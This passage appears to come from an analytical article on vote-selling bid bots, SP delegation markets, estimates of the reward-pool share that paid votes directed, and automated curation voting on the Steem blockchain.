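When a buyer breaks even, the seller's total income from the vote does not depend on how the rules divide payouts between authors and curators. After the split became equal in 2019, a representative of the vote-selling service MinnowBooster commented under *HF 21 - P2P Vote Selling IS Better than Bot Delegation!* that a buyer who paid 1 SBD now needed a vote worth 2 SBD to get the money back. The seller would collect the other 1 SBD as curation rewards, for a total of 2 SBD, the full value of the vote.

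Selling votes also had practical advantages over self-voting. The seller did not have to write ten comments a day, and if someone downvoted the post, the buyer, who had already paid, bore the loss. Many bots voted largely with borrowed SP and had to share their income with the lenders, but these were often large holders who would otherwise have had to choose between honest voting and self-voting. Lexiconical saw bid bots as the natural result of rules that rewarded selfishness, and thought the alternative was a site where 99% of activity was self-voting.

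Unlike a bid bot, MinnowBooster set its price with a formula, which left the buyer a profit of a few percent. A buyer might pay about 73 for a vote that paid the author 75. The buyer knew the rate in advance, whatever other buyers did, but still bore the risk that token prices would fall before the payout.

A seller that charges less for a vote than the vote earns the buyer will attract more buyers than it can serve, so it has to ration its votes. Randowhale did this by pausing sales. According to a commenter under *Benefits of Pay for Votes* (2017), MinnowBooster limited users to 1 SBD a day. An auction needs no such limit because extra demand raises the price. An auction becomes more like a fixed-price sale when the bid bot limits both bidders' profits and their losses. *Introducing a more balanced approach to bidding bots*, written by a bot owner, proposed setting both limits to zero,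 which would have fixed the price at the break-even point.

### Why authors bought votes

Some authors bought votes to make money. One commenter under Villanueva's post lived in Thailand and used the bots daily, during daytime hours when most American buyers were asleep and rounds were less crowded. The commenter reported withdrawing $1,600 to cover expenses for January 2018. Other authors wanted a place on the trending page, which ranked posts by pending rewards. Villanueva was one of them and did not expect to reach the top ten without bots.

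Newcomers often had to choose between buying votes and getting almost none. In Thelwall's study, their first posts typically earned next to nothing. One commenter under *BidBots* wrote that a member without thousands of dollars to invest could write a Stephen King novel every week and still grow old before earning anything. Buying votes also raised an account's public reputation score, and another commenter there had seen theirs go from 41.8 to 43.1.

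*Bidbot Usage Correlation With STEEM & SBD Prices* (jaredcwillis, 2018) covers six months of transfers to 35 bid bots, from July 2017 to January 2018. Bidding rose with the prices of STEEM and SBD in December and fell with them in January, though it followed them less closely from day to day. One explanation is speculation, since buyers paid at once and received the payout up to a week later. But the comparison is based on charts, and the number of bots was growing over the same period, so it can't show how much of the increase the prices caused.

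Price movements also created bargains. SBD was supposed to be worth $1, but in the winter of 2017–18 it traded at about $12, while STEEM was below $2. The bots that accepted both currencies counted 1 SBD and 1 STEEM as equal bids. In *Steem Bot Tracker – Major Update Regarding SBD Prices!*, yabapmatt showed that a vote worth $10.78 from the bot @booster cost $12.18 if the bid was 1 SBD, but $1.72 if it was 1 STEEM. Inertia later changed Dr. Otto to convert bids at the market rate.

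Informed buyers could also exploit a delay in the payout rules. The blockchain converted rewards using the median STEEM price from the previous three and a half days, so payouts kept growing for a while after the market price rose suddenly. A buyer who waited until shortly before a post paid out could estimate fairly well what the vote would earn. One commenter under Villanueva's post claimed to have used this delay to buy votes worth $37.23 for $7.19.

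The timing of purchases suggests that many buyers were after profit. *Analysis of Timing of Upvote Bot Use* (miniature-tiger, 2018) measured when bid bots voted for posts published on 18 December 2017. Their votes clustered in the first three hours, when they could still lift a post onto the trending page, and again between the start of the sixth day and the close of voting. Over half of the bots' voting by value came after the first three and a half days. Late votes did little to attract readers, but they left other users little time to downvote a bad post.

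A large holder named grumpycat then campaigned to make bots refuse posts older than three and a half days. For posts published on 18 January 2018, only 10% of the voting came after that limit. The second burst had moved to the last 24 hours before it, which suggests those buyers still wanted to vote as late as possible. December's price swings made late buying unusually attractive, so the share of late voting on an ordinary day may have been smaller.

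### The advertising defence

Operators defended bid bots as advertising. Yabapmatt argued that authors should buy votes to gain readers, followers and unpaid votes, and should expect to lose a little on the purchase. If the votes alone made a profit, spammers would post worthless material to collect it. Yabapmatt therefore set the bot @postpromoter to accept bids of up to 110% of their break-even value and recommended the same to others. The software also let operators refuse posts less than 20 minutes old, so that authors could no longer take nearly all of the quarter of rewards set aside for curators.

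In *Benefits of Pay for Votes*, Inertia argued more broadly that holders could do as they liked with their stake, and that anyone who objected could use their own stake to oppose them. Inertia also argued that paid votes would make STEEM more valuable as more people used them, and that one person's gain did not have to be another's loss. Inertia agreed that rewards for bad content were a real drawback but thought downvotes, perhaps even paid ones, could deal with it.

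A commenter replied that the reward pool was zero-sum, because whatever one post received was no longer available to the rest. Inertia conceded that parts of the system were zero-sum but said the platform as a whole was not. The distinction is reasonable, since advertising that brought in new readers could in principle raise the value of everyone's STEEM. But that possible gain doesn't help an author whose payout shrinks today, and inertia offered no measurements of it.

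In the debate under *BidBots*, rentmoney compared vote-selling to any other service that customers pay for willingly. A critic agreed that the buyers were willing but replied that the bots were taking rewards from other users without their consent. The critic wanted Steemit to sell clearly labeled advertising space instead and return the money to the reward pool.

The critic's point holds even under yabapmatt's rule that buyers should lose money. If bids on a vote worth 100 reach the limit of 82.5, the buyers get back 75 and pay a net 7.5 for publicity. The seller receives 82.5 from the buyers and 25 in curation rewards, a total of 107.5. Of this, 100 comes from the reward pool and would otherwise have been shared among other authors.

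## Delegation: renting out voting power

A bid bot can sell only as much voting weight as its account controls. Most bots owned very little SP, so they borrowed it. *Proof-of-Brain or Power-of-Bid(bot), that is the question* (lostmine27, 2019) reports that owners had lent bid bots about 22.3 million SP by the end of 2018. Two accounts, @freedom and @blocktrades, supplied about 9 million of it. The 22.3 million equalled about 19% of the SP of accounts that had voted that December. *Bots*, written a few weeks later, gives a figure of under 12%, but that is a share of all SP, including SP whose owners never voted.

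### From loan to rent

Ned Scott had promoted delegation as a way to sponsor good curators, but the same operation works for lending SP to a bot. In January 2018 a witness who ran a bid bot explained the arrangement to potential lenders, as jerrybanfield (2018), in *New Automatic Daily Payouts of 60% APR for Steem Power Delegations!*. It works like this:

1. The owner names the bot and an amount of SP, and signs the delegation with a private key.
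2. The bot's votes now carry the weight of the borrowed SP. The bot also earns the curation rewards from those votes, but it can't withdraw the SP, which still belongs to the owner, as *About steemit* explains.
3. The bot auctions its votes to authors.
4. Once a day, the bot pays the owners in STEEM and SBD, in proportion to how much SP each has lent.
5. The owner can end the loan at any time without asking the operator. The SP comes back after seven days, a delay that stops the same stake from voting twice.

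Over 18 days, jerrybanfield's lenders received 4,628 STEEM on 157,603 SP, or about 257 STEEM a day. A full year at that rate would have returned 59.6%. One account, @freedom, had supplied 62% of the SP.

In *The return of the bid-bot*, verodato describes delegation as a credit market without credit risk. Owners can get their SP back without the bot's help, so if it stops paying, they lose only the rent it owes them. Daily payments keep that amount small.

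Verodato matched delegations to the bot @postpromoter with its payments to the same accounts, and found that the lenders' return had fallen to 24% a year by June 2018. Verodato attributes the fall to the crash in cryptocurrency prices. A better explanation is that SBD, which made up half of authors' rewards, had lost its unusually high winter price, so authors could no longer afford to bid as much for a vote. A lower STEEM price alone would not explain the fall, because the stake and the payments were both measured in dollars and would have shrunk together.

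### Owning votes without using them

Services aimed these offers at owners who did not want to read posts. Techblogger's *Delegation Leasing Market Made Simple!* recommended that investors lend their SP if they were "not good at curating content" or lacked the time or inclination. Minnowfairy's *Delegate your steem power and earn passive income* addressed people whose SP sat idle while they worked or slept.

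The whole reward pool was distributed even when some SP went unused. If an owner with 1% of the voting stake stopped voting, other voters decided where those 538 STEEM a day went. Lending the SP to a bid bot instead sent the money to posts whose authors had paid the bot for votes.

When the owner of a vote delegates it to a skilled curator, someone other than the owner also decides how to use it, but the curator still judges the posts. With a bid bot, the owner compares rates of return, the bot votes according to the bids, and authors pay for votes on their own posts. Unless the bot's operator screens posts, nobody has to decide whether a post deserves the money.

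Steem's designers had expected large holders to vote responsibly because they had the most to lose if the currency fell. But an owner with 1% of all STEEM collects the full rent on their SP and bears only about 1% of any loss in the currency's total value.

### Leases, vote-selling and delegation bots

Owners could lend SP to other users as well as to bid bots. On MinnowBooster's leasing market, a borrower requested an amount of SP for a number of weeks and paid the whole rent in advance. MinnowBooster held the money and paid it out to the owner daily. MinnowBooster's *Investors* reports that its writer had lent just under 65,000 SP through 66 such leases and was earning about 83 STEEM a day.

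Borrowers could use the SP as they liked. Some wanted it to support their local communities, but they had to compete for it with vote-sellers. According to BuildTeam's *20 Million STEEM Power Leasing Milestone Achieved!*, the market had 2 million SP on lease in 2019, at an average rent of 16.22% a year. In the comments, a company representative put the return from selling votes at 18.2% and pointed out that people would lease SP to resell its votes whenever that was profitable. A community that borrowed SP for honest curation therefore paid rent that depended partly on the price of votes.

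In a second arrangement, owners kept their SP and let a service sell votes from their accounts. They gave the service permission to vote in their name and chose a minimum level of voting power, such as 80%. Whenever the account's voting power rose above that level, the service could sell another vote. Owners could still vote by hand.

*Steem Experiments* tested two of these services for a week, with 120 SP in each account. SmartMarket, run by Smartsteem, sold 89 votes and paid 0.63 SBD. MinnowBooster sold 53 votes and paid 0.42 SBD. That was about 25% more per unit of voting power used, but MinnowBooster left the account at full power for long periods. These figures exclude curation rewards. *Steem Experiments* suggests vote-selling for people who need cash, are going on holiday, or are leaving Steem and waiting to withdraw their SP.

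Smartsteem initially aimed to be stricter. In *smartsteem*, Therealwolf (2017) complained that authors were buying their way onto the trending page with votes worth $50 to $100, and promised to sell votes only to authors whom moderators had approved. The moderators rated authors rather than individual posts because checking every post would take too long. Two years later, Smartsteem's *The Future* (2019) listed selling only to approved authors among the things that "didn't work out", although the service still blacklisted some users.

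The third arrangement, the delegation bot, repays its lenders with votes on their own posts. Jsup (2021) offered lenders one vote a day, worth about ten times a full-strength vote of their own. For example, an owner might lend 1,000 SP to a bot that controls 10,000 SP in total. The limit on voting power lets the bot cast ten full votes a day, and the owner, who supplied a tenth of the stake, gets one of them. That vote has 10,000 SP behind it, as much as ten full self-votes from the owner's 1,000 SP.

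A delegation bot therefore pools its lenders' self-votes. A lender gets a day's worth of self-votes for writing one post instead of ten, and the vote comes from another account. Jsup's multiple later rose to about 14, probably because lenders who didn't post left more voting power for those who did.

Jsup also began to share its curation rewards. By then authors and curators split payouts equally. In the operator's example, a lender of 1,000 SP received a daily vote that carried 14,000 SP and was worth $0.11. The lender would get $0.055 as the author and 90% of the other $0.055 as a curation reward, about $0.10 in total. At the same rate, ten full self-votes from the 1,000 SP would have earned about $0.08.

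A lender gets the daily vote "no matter what he posts", according to *ᔕᑕᗷ Upvotebots*. Lenders have to publish every day to get the full return, and *Let's talk about voting bots* blames this for filling the trending page with posts that few people care to read. When lenders did not post, the bot in *omg 1333 revenue* tried to sell their votes. Palmer (2025) reports in *Checking in on STEEM's delegation bot holdings* that by February 2025 delegation bots owned about 4.5% of all SP but controlled 37.6%.

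### An owner's choice in 2019

Just before the August 2019 rule change, Smartsteem paid vote-sellers 85% of the sale price and let them keep their curation rewards. Owners who delegated voting power to its bid bot received all of the buyers' payments, while the bot kept the curation rewards. The table applies these terms to the account with 1% of the voting stake, using the same pool of 53,800 STEEM a day. It assumes that buyers break even and curation rewards are average.

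| Choice | STEEM per day | Work for the owner | Who loses if others downvote the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest voting | 135 | Reading posts and voting | The author, and the owner as curator |
| Self-voting | 538 | Ten posts or comments a day | The owner |
| Selling votes from one's own account | 477 | Setting it up once | The buyer, and the owner as curator |
| Delegating to the bid bot | 404 | Setting it up once | The buyer, and the bot as curator |

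Delegating paid three times as much as honest voting and required no reading. It paid a quarter less than self-voting, so it became the better choice if downvotes would cancel more than 25% of the self-voter's rewards. The threshold was only about 11% when the alternative was selling votes from one's own account. Steady downvoting of bought posts would eventually reduce lenders' income too, because authors would bid less, but no single downvote reduced the rent a lender had already received.

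When a reader asked jerrybanfield whether to delegate or self-vote, the reply also mentioned that self-voters received half of their author rewards as locked SP, while lenders could spend their rental income immediately.

### Tracing the suppliers

To study how people used Steemit, Li and Palanisamy collected 539,817,204 operations by 1,120,166 accounts, from the first block in March 2016 to the end of August 2018. An operation is any action a user records on the blockchain, such as a post, vote, payment or delegation.

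To find likely vote-sellers, they looked for payments whose memo contained only a link to one of the sender's recent posts. If the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication, they counted the recipient as a suspected bot. They also used this test to estimate how many payments on Steem were for votes.

Li and Palanisamy then traced where the 30 highest-earning suspected bots got their voting weight. Most had several suppliers, and a few had many. Large holders delegated VESTS to the bots, and the bots sent them regular payments, which the researchers call rent. The largest supplier, who was also behind the most successful witness, had earned over $1.5 million this way.

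A loan combined with regular payments between the same two accounts is much better evidence of renting than a loan alone. The dollar figure is less certain. Li and Palanisamy converted all payments at fixed exchange rates, but the prices of STEEM and SBD changed a lot, so the supplier could have made more or less than $1.5 million by selling the tokens as they arrived.

They do not name the supplier, but it was probably @freedom. *The twelve million dollar miner*, from 2017, describes @freedom as an account that held 3% of all STEEM, had never posted, and had handed its witness votes to another account. This matches Li and Palanisamy's description of the owner behind the most powerful voter in witness elections. In *The return of the @upme bid-bot*, Verodato found that @freedom supplied 99.4% of the bot's borrowed SP and received $509,701 from it in seven months, on an average loan of about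 $2 million.

### Why owners delegated

Delegation records show who lent SP, to whom, when and how much, but not why. *Delegation. Undelegation. Cool-Down Period* lists helping friends and supporting new projects as reasons alongside profit, and Steemit itself lent small amounts of SP to most new users. The 2,563,749 delegation operations up to November 2019 in the *SteemOps* dataset (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2021) therefore can't all be counted as rentals.

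Paulag's *Analysing the Delegation Ratio on Steemit* found that owners had delegated about 32% of all VESTS, and that the largest accounts supplied almost 74% of this. Paulag could find no accurate way to separate free loans from paid ones, so the analysis treated every account that had ever delegated to a known bid bot as a paid lender and all others as generous. This counts someone who rented out SP through MinnowBooster as generous, and permanently counts someone who tried a bid bot once as a paid lender.

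Payments back to the owner are useful evidence, but they also need interpreting. The curation project described in alsarzilsiam's *Important Information for Those Considering Delegation* paid lenders about 0.325 STEEM a day per 1,000 SP, or about 12% a year, from its curation rewards rather than from selling votes. Jerrybanfield's bot did sell votes, but it gave as much STEEM to community projects as to its lenders, some of whom may have cared about both the projects and the payments. Most of @upme's outgoing payments had encrypted memos, so outsiders could see who received the money but not what it was for.

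Votes sold from an owner's own account are even harder to detect, because they involve no delegation. Lostmine27 looked for payments from one bot to accounts that had not lent it any SP, and estimated that vote-selling made up nearly 40% of the bot's payouts. A reviewer replied that Smartsteem and MinnowBooster let sellers keep their earnings as a balance with the service, so a sale might not lead to any payment on the blockchain. Smartsteem also spread purchases over several sellers. Its *Two Ways to Earn With SmartSteem* advertised that a $10 order could arrive as votes of $5, $3 and $2, and claimed that this looked more natural and gave buyers the benefits "with zero shame".

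Another commenter under lostmine27's post said they knew for a fact that some of the main lenders did not really want to be in the business but felt they had to be to keep up. On the ledger, their delegations look the same as those of owners who were happy to take the money.

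## How much of the reward pool was bought

The best-supported estimate is that known vote-selling services directed between a quarter and a third of the reward pool in the months when anyone measured their votes. The ledger records every vote and payment but doesn't mark which votes were sold, so an analyst has to decide which accounts were selling, and then whether to add up the value of their votes, their income, or the earnings of the posts they voted for. Steemit users tried all three methods for 2018, and their estimates ranged from 10% to nearly 50%.

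### What the votes were worth

The most direct method is to add up the rshares of votes from a list of bots and convert the total into STEEM. *24 hrs analysis of Bid-Bot usage in Steemit* (Firedream, 2018) does this for the 24 hours from the evening of 22 May 2018. Steem Bot Tracker listed 99 bots at the time, and firedream counted only the 19 that held 95% of the group's voting value. Those 19 cast 3,297 votes worth 11,302 STEEM, or about 23% of the pool's daily intake, which firedream put at 49,824 STEEM.

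Adding the missing 5% for the 80 smaller bots raises this to just under 24%. Using the daily intake of 53,800 STEEM that Li and Palanisamy give for that August would lower it to 22%.

Paulag's *How Much of the Rewards Pool is Paid out by BitBots Votes* (2018) covers all of February 2018 and also puts the bots' share at almost 24%. Paulag multiplied the strength of each bot vote by the value of that bot's full-strength vote, then compared the total with the payouts on posts published that month. Both figures are approximate, because the vote values dated from after February and some of February's votes went to posts from January.

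The first version of that analysis valued the bots' votes for the month at about 6,000 SBD, because Paulag had accidentally used some data from 2017. A reader named crokkon had calculated that authors paid sixteen of the bots about 300,000 SBD in the same month, and Paulag corrected the mistake.

On one day in August 2018, bid bots and other paid voting services cast 1.03% of all votes, but those votes carried 28.17% of the total value. The average paid vote was worth about 27 times as much as the average vote. *Daily Steem Stats Report Friday August 31 2018* gives a lower share of votes for paid bots, between 0.57% and 0.67% of each day's votes in the last week of the month.

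Only the August count has a separate figure for votes sold from owners' own accounts. These votes, sold through Smartsteem and MinnowBooster, carried another 5.26% of the value, for a total of 33.43%. Such sales involve no delegation and often no visible payment, but the votes could be traced because they were signed with the services' own keys. The total leaves out Smartsteem sellers who had connected through a separate login service. All votes sent through that login carried 4.2% of the value, so including the missing ones would add about four points at most.

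### What the bots earned

Other analyses measure the sellers' income. *Bidbot Income Analysis shows bid bots earned 19% of the Rewards Pool* (Paulag, 2018) counts both the bids that authors sent to listed bots and the curation rewards the bots collected. Together these equalled 19.1% of all the author and curation rewards that users claimed between 1 January and 28 December 2018. Four bots accounted for about half of this income.

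When buyers break even, a seller's income equals the value of the vote, so this figure should be close to the others. It compares the size of the bots' income with the size of the pool. It doesn't mean that 19.1% of the pool went to the bots, because authors could pay for votes with tokens bought on an exchange.

The 19.1% probably understates how much the bots' votes directed. Paulag found that bids equalled 18.85% of author rewards, or about 14 STEEM for every 100 in the pool. If the bots' votes directed 24 of those 100, authors would have received three quarters of that, or 18. Buyers would have made a profit of more than 25% on their bids all year, although competition in the auctions should have removed most of it. Either the bots' share of votes was below 24% for much of the year, or Paulag's query missed some of the bids. It counted only transfers with a web link in the memo, so it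 left out bids that authors paid from a balance they already held with a service.

The choice of currency made an even larger difference. For the first half of 2018, *Steemits Bidbot Business Income Analysis 2018 Half 1*, also by Paulag, put the bots' income at 10.4% of all rewards. That analysis measured bids in SBD, although many bots also accepted STEEM. Three months later, *STEEM's Bidbot Business Income Analysis 2018 YTD* included both currencies, converted everything to VESTS, and put the share at 19.5% for January to mid-October. The later analysis shows the bots' share rising until June and then falling, so a change in behavior can't explain the lower figure for the first half.

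In *Proof-of-Brain or Power-of-Bid(bot), that is the question*, lostmine27 instead counted all the author rewards of any post that a bid bot had voted for. Such posts received 32.1% of author rewards in 2018 and 34.7% at the end of the year. This is a good measure of how much money went to the customers of bid bots, but it overstates what the bots contributed because it includes rewards from everyone else's votes. If a bot adds 20 STEEM to a post that had earned 60, the method counts all 80.

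Lostmine27 guessed that votes sold from owners' accounts, paid memberships and similar schemes would bring the total to 40 or 50%, but gave no count in the post to support this. Counts of the bots' share of curation rewards also differ. Lostmine27 started from Paulag's list of bots and found that they took 20.4% of the year's rewards, while Paulag found 25.95%.

### Matching payments to votes

All of these analyses depend on someone's list of bots. Li and Palanisamy worked without one by matching payments that carried only a post link with the recipient's later vote for that post, the same test that had led them to the bots' suppliers.

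Of 18,172,530 payments between March 2016 and August 2018, 5,031,737 carried only a link to a post. The matching vote followed in 2,939,051 of those cases, or 16.17% of all payments. The busiest recipient made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million, or about $9 a trade.

The 16.17% is a share of the number of payments of any kind. It is easy to mistake for a share of rewards, especially since it is close to Paulag's 19%. An author who sends ten bots 1 SBD each makes ten payments, while an investor who moves 100,000 STEEM to an exchange makes one. The bots could therefore have directed 5% or 50% of the pool and the figure would have been the same. The total also includes more than a year of payments from before the first bid bot existed.

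The method is good at finding sellers. When Li and Palanisamy mapped the bots that 30 frequent buyers had paid, most had names containing words such as "boost", "promote", "whale" or "upvote". The method can produce false positives, since a link-only payment followed by a vote might be a gift between friends, but it is hard to believe that nearly three million of these payments were gifts.

It probably misses more sales than it counts by mistake. It counts a sale only if the account that receives the payment also casts the vote, which excludes purchases that Smartsteem spread over several sellers. The buyer must also be the post's author, which excludes bids that agents placed for others. One such agent, @steemium, appeared among Paulag's biggest buyers of the year. These arrangements may explain some of the two million link-only payments that no matching vote followed. Others were presumably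 bids that a bot had rejected. Li and Palanisamy add that smarter bots could escape detection completely by taking payment in Bitcoin or a privacy-focused cryptocurrency.

### A defensible range

| Measurement | Period | What it counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulag, February | February 2018 | Value of listed bots' votes | Payouts on the month's posts | Almost 24% |
| Firedream | 22–23 May 2018 | Value of 19 bots' votes | The pool's daily intake | 23% |
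| One-day count | August 2018 | Value of paid services' votes | Value of all votes | 28%, or 33% with votes sold from owners' accounts |
| Paulag, full year | 2018 | Bots' bids and curation rewards | All rewards claimed | 19% |
| Lostmine27 | 2018 | Author rewards of posts with a bot's vote | All author rewards | 32% |
| Li and Palanisamy | March 2016 to August 2018 | Payments followed by a matching vote | All payments | 16% of payments |

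Only the first three rows measure the share of the pool directed by sold votes. They come from different months and lists of bots, but all fall between 23% and 28% before counting sales from owners' own accounts. That agreement is the main reason to trust the lower end of the range, a quarter. The upper end, a third, depends on a single day, though the missing Smartsteem votes suggest that it isn't too high for that day. With 53,800 STEEM entering the pool daily, the range is about 13,000 to 18,000 STEEM a day.

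Whether the range holds outside those months is less clear. According to *STEEM's Bidbot Business Income Analysis 2018 YTD*, the number of posts submitted to bots each day fell by 75% between May and October. But posts on Steem as a whole had also fallen, by about 63%, and the blockchain pays out the full pool however few people post. Lostmine27's figures for the end of the year are slightly above the annual average, so the bots seem to have kept their share as the site shrank. None of these analyses gives a share for the second half of 2017, when bid bots first spread.

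Some of the remaining two thirds or three quarters of the pool also went to posts that voters had not chosen on merit. Paulag labeled 62.49% of February's payouts "organic", but warned that this only meant the votes came from accounts outside the known bots and apps. The figure included automatic votes, self-votes and votes from any seller who wasn't on the list.

Voting rings are the largest unknown. Two members who vote for each other every day don't need to pay each other, so they leave no transfers or delegations to trace and no service to list. Their regular mutual votes appear on the ledger, but friends who enjoy each other's writing produce the same pattern. When a reader asked about self-votes, firedream wondered how much of the pool was left after bots, self-votes and "circle voters", and promised to look for a way to measure it. The reader replied that circle voters would be much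 harder to count. Private deals settled in cash or another currency are just as hard to detect, and nobody has estimated their size.

### Who bought votes and who gained

Firedream's 24 hours of votes went to 2,225 posts by 1,488 authors. Half of the value went to 163 of the posts, which averaged about 35 STEEM each. The other 2,062 posts averaged less than 3 STEEM.

About half of the buyers were small accounts, with under 100 SP, and they received a quarter of the value. Accounts with 100 to 500 SP made up another quarter of the buyers and also received a quarter of the value. The rest, with more than 500 SP, received about half. One commenter was pleased that the bots served small users, which is true by number of customers but much less so by value. Firedream's method counts SP an account has borrowed and excludes SP it has lent, so a large holder who had delegated nearly everything would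 be counted as a small account.

Paulag counted 2,499 authors sending bids on 30 April 2018, but only 894 on 30 June. By the end of June, the remaining buyers were sending the bots more SBD than all authors were claiming in rewards. Paulag took this as a sign that people were withdrawing their locked SP to pay for votes, and one user had described doing so. Some may instead have been spending savings, since the blockchain was issuing far fewer SBD than in May.

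A buyer's gain is the value of the vote minus its price. Mishra's *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion* compared authors who bought votes with authors who did not, and found that buyers earned an extra $29 a week in rewards. The most productive authors gained the most, while the least productive may not have made a profit after paying for the votes.

The $29 is a difference in rewards before subtracting the cost of votes, so an author who spent $29 a week on votes and only broke even would show the same gap. Buyers may also differ from other authors in other ways, for instance by treating Steemit as a job, so an author who started buying votes could not count on earning $29 more. Mishra found that buyers stayed active on the site for longer than other authors, although they gradually contributed less.

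Mishra also reports that as more authors bought votes, the overall quality of contributions and the platform's market value both declined. This finding covers the whole site and doesn't show that any particular promoted post was bad. None of the estimates of the bots' share involved reading the posts. When a commenter took the 23% for the share of spam, Firedream explained that it was the share of the pool the bots used. It would equal the share that went to spam through the bots only if every post they voted for was worthless. Many newcomers bought votes because nobody would otherwise see their work, however good it was.

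Some evidence suggests that people responded to posts with bot votes. Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform*, found that more bot engagement on Steemit was associated with more human engagement, though the link weakened as a post gathered votes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots voted only for posts that everyone else ignored. But human engagement is a poor measure of quality on a site that pays people to vote, since a curator may vote for a promoted post in the hope of sharing its payout.

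## Automated voting and automated posting

Curators who voted for promoted posts in that hope often used a program to do the voting. These bots earned a share of the quarter of each payout that Steem set aside for curators, rather than selling anything. Other bots wrote posts to compete for the three quarters that went to authors. In *Let's talk about voting bots*, Palmer sorts voting bots into generations. The first simply automated voting and the second sought curation rewards, and Palmer places both before the bots that took payments.

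### Voting from a list

An autovoter is a program that votes for chosen authors on its owner's behalf. The owner picks the authors, a vote strength and a delay, and the program votes that long after one of them publishes. *Bots* names Steemvoter and Steemauto as two services of this kind. They were convenient for anyone who did not visit the site every day, because voting power stops recharging at 100% and an owner who leaves it there loses any further recharge.

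Other programs chose posts as well as voting for them. Mosteiro calls these curation bots and says they vote for posts that are likely to succeed, judged by fixed criteria such as keywords. Eight of the ten accounts that earned the most curation rewards in July 2018 were voting bots of some type. This doesn't show that they chose posts well, since a bid bot with a huge borrowed stake would also rank near the top.

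*What is the reward pool share of vote sellers* (2018), crokkon's count of paid votes on one day in August 2018, also found that two autovoting services together cast more than 42% of all votes. The *Daily Steem Stats Report* (2018) for 2 August shows between 620,000 and 777,000 votes a day in the preceding week, so the two services were probably casting around 300,000 a day. One commenter guessed that Steemvoter and people's private bots would bring the automated share well above half.

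The 42% is a share of the number of votes, and the share of rewards could have been very different, as it was for the paid services that day.

Another commenter went a little too far in treating the figure as the reason nobody was reading. Someone may automate votes for a writer they have enjoyed for years and read the posts later. And most upvotes on Reddit, which does not pay voters, come from people who have not read the post, according to research that Thelwall cites. But an automatic vote arrives whether the day's post is good or bad, so it gives the author no reason to write a better one.

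### Why timing paid

The curation formula rewarded votes that came before other people's votes, and the early-vote penalty took back part of the reward from anyone who voted in the first 30 minutes. Suppose a post ends with 100 units of rshares and earns 40 STEEM, of which 10 go to curators. A curator who adds one unit would earn 0.10 STEEM if curators shared the money in proportion to their votes. Under the actual formula, the reward depends on when the vote arrives:

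| Position and time of the vote | Share kept after the penalty | Reward in STEEM |
|---|---|---|
| First, after 6 seconds | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| First, after 90 seconds | 5% | 0.05 |
| First, after 15 minutes | 50% | 0.50 |
| First, after 29 minutes | 97% | 0.97 |
| First, after 30 minutes | 100% | 1.00 |
| Last, any time after 30 minutes | 100% | 0.05 |

The first voter at the half-hour mark earns twenty times as much as the last voter for the same vote on the same post. *Mind your votes*, an early guide for curators, describes a post on which the user bravenewcoin earned a larger share of the curation rewards than Ned Scott, who had 700 times as much SP but voted about five hours later.

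A program can vote on every post by a user's favorite authors thirty minutes after it appears, which nobody could do by hand. Li and Palanisamy looked for signs of such timing by summing the rshares from all votes cast in each second after publication, for posts up to August 2018. They found peaks at 6 and 1,803 seconds. Steem produces a block every three seconds, so the second peak fell in the first block after the thirty-minute penalty ended.

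The later peak is strong evidence that voters were following the reward rule, because people who vote when they finish reading would not cluster in one three-second block half an hour after publication. Some voters in the peak may have read the post and then waited, but the rule determined when they voted. *Analysis of Timing of Upvote Bot Use* likewise describes a large proportion of an author's followers voting during the half hour or at its end.

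Curators could do better by voting just before minute 30. If many autovoters are waiting for minute 30, a curator who votes at minute 29 gives up 3% of the reward but gets ahead of them all. Guides told readers that the penalty for early voting ended at 30 minutes, and many voters apparently chose that time without calculating what everyone else would do.

The peak at 6 seconds needs a different explanation. Li and Palanisamy think it shows that many curators were still trying to vote early, but a curator who votes after 6 seconds keeps only a three-hundredth of the reward. Some voters may have misunderstood the penalty. Others had good reason to ignore it, because the forfeited money went to the author until September 2018. A fan could therefore give an author nearly the full value of a vote, and an author who voted for their own post from a second account lost almost nothing. Six seconds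 is too short to read a post, so the votes must have come from programs or from people who had decided beforehand.

Li and Palanisamy also split voters by stake. Those with under 10,000 VESTS, or about 5 SP, showed no particular attention to timing, while the three larger groups contributed more to both peaks. This makes sense, since someone with 5 SP gains a tiny fraction of a cent from perfect timing. Curation rewards were also concentrated around the second peak, but total rewards would be concentrated there even if timing made no difference, because so much of the voting happened then.

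Shortening the penalty window did not remove the advantage of automation. Smartsteem told its customers in 2019 that the window, already down from 30 minutes to 15, would shrink to 5. One curator who had always voted by hand then switched much of their voting to an autovoter, explaining that they could not read a post, or even be online, within five minutes of its publication.

### Voting ahead of a known vote

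The formula's square roots were meant to reward curators for predicting what others would like. Curators could earn the same reward more easily by arranging the later votes or finding out about them in advance.

An owner who joins a vote-following list picks a manager to follow, and the owner's account then automatically votes for every post the manager votes for. Users called this trailing. The manager always votes before the followers. If ten accounts with equal stakes are the only ones to vote for a post, and all of them wait out the penalty, the manager receives 32% of the curators' share and the last follower 5%. The followers' votes make the posts popular, so the manager doesn't need to guess which posts will become popular.

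Curation groups ran some of the lists and searched for good posts by unknown authors. Users who followed these lists put their idle stake behind work they would never have found themselves. But the formula paid a manager just as much for leading followers to a friend's one-line post.

Bid bots supplied an even better signal. An author who bought a vote sent a public payment with a link to the post, sometimes hours before the bot voted. Anyone who watched for these payments could vote for the post first, which users called front-running. It worked like this:

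1. An author pays a bid bot to vote for a post that has no other votes.
2. The front-runner's program reads the payment and adds one unit of rshares to the post, once the penalty has ended.
3. The bot's round closes and its vote adds 99 units.
4. After seven days the post earns 40 STEEM, and the front-runner collects 1 STEEM of the curators' 10.

The front-runner's vote directed 0.4 STEEM from the pool and earned 1 STEEM, two and a half times what a self-vote of the same size would have paid. The hard part of matching a self-vote through honest curation had been finding posts that ended up with at least sixteen times one's own contribution. Bid bots made such posts easy to find, at least for accounts much smaller than the bots.

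The extra vote earned the author slightly more but cut the bid bot's curation reward from 9.9 STEEM to 9. The front-runner took some risk, because the bot might reject the bid or someone might downvote the post.

The user abh12345, who ran a weekly league table of curators, explains in *HF21* (2019) that some authors bought large votes so regularly that front-runners could vote for everything they published, without watching for payments. According to abh12345, the curators at the top of the table combined autovotes with front-running, and this had been the best source of curation rewards for almost two years.

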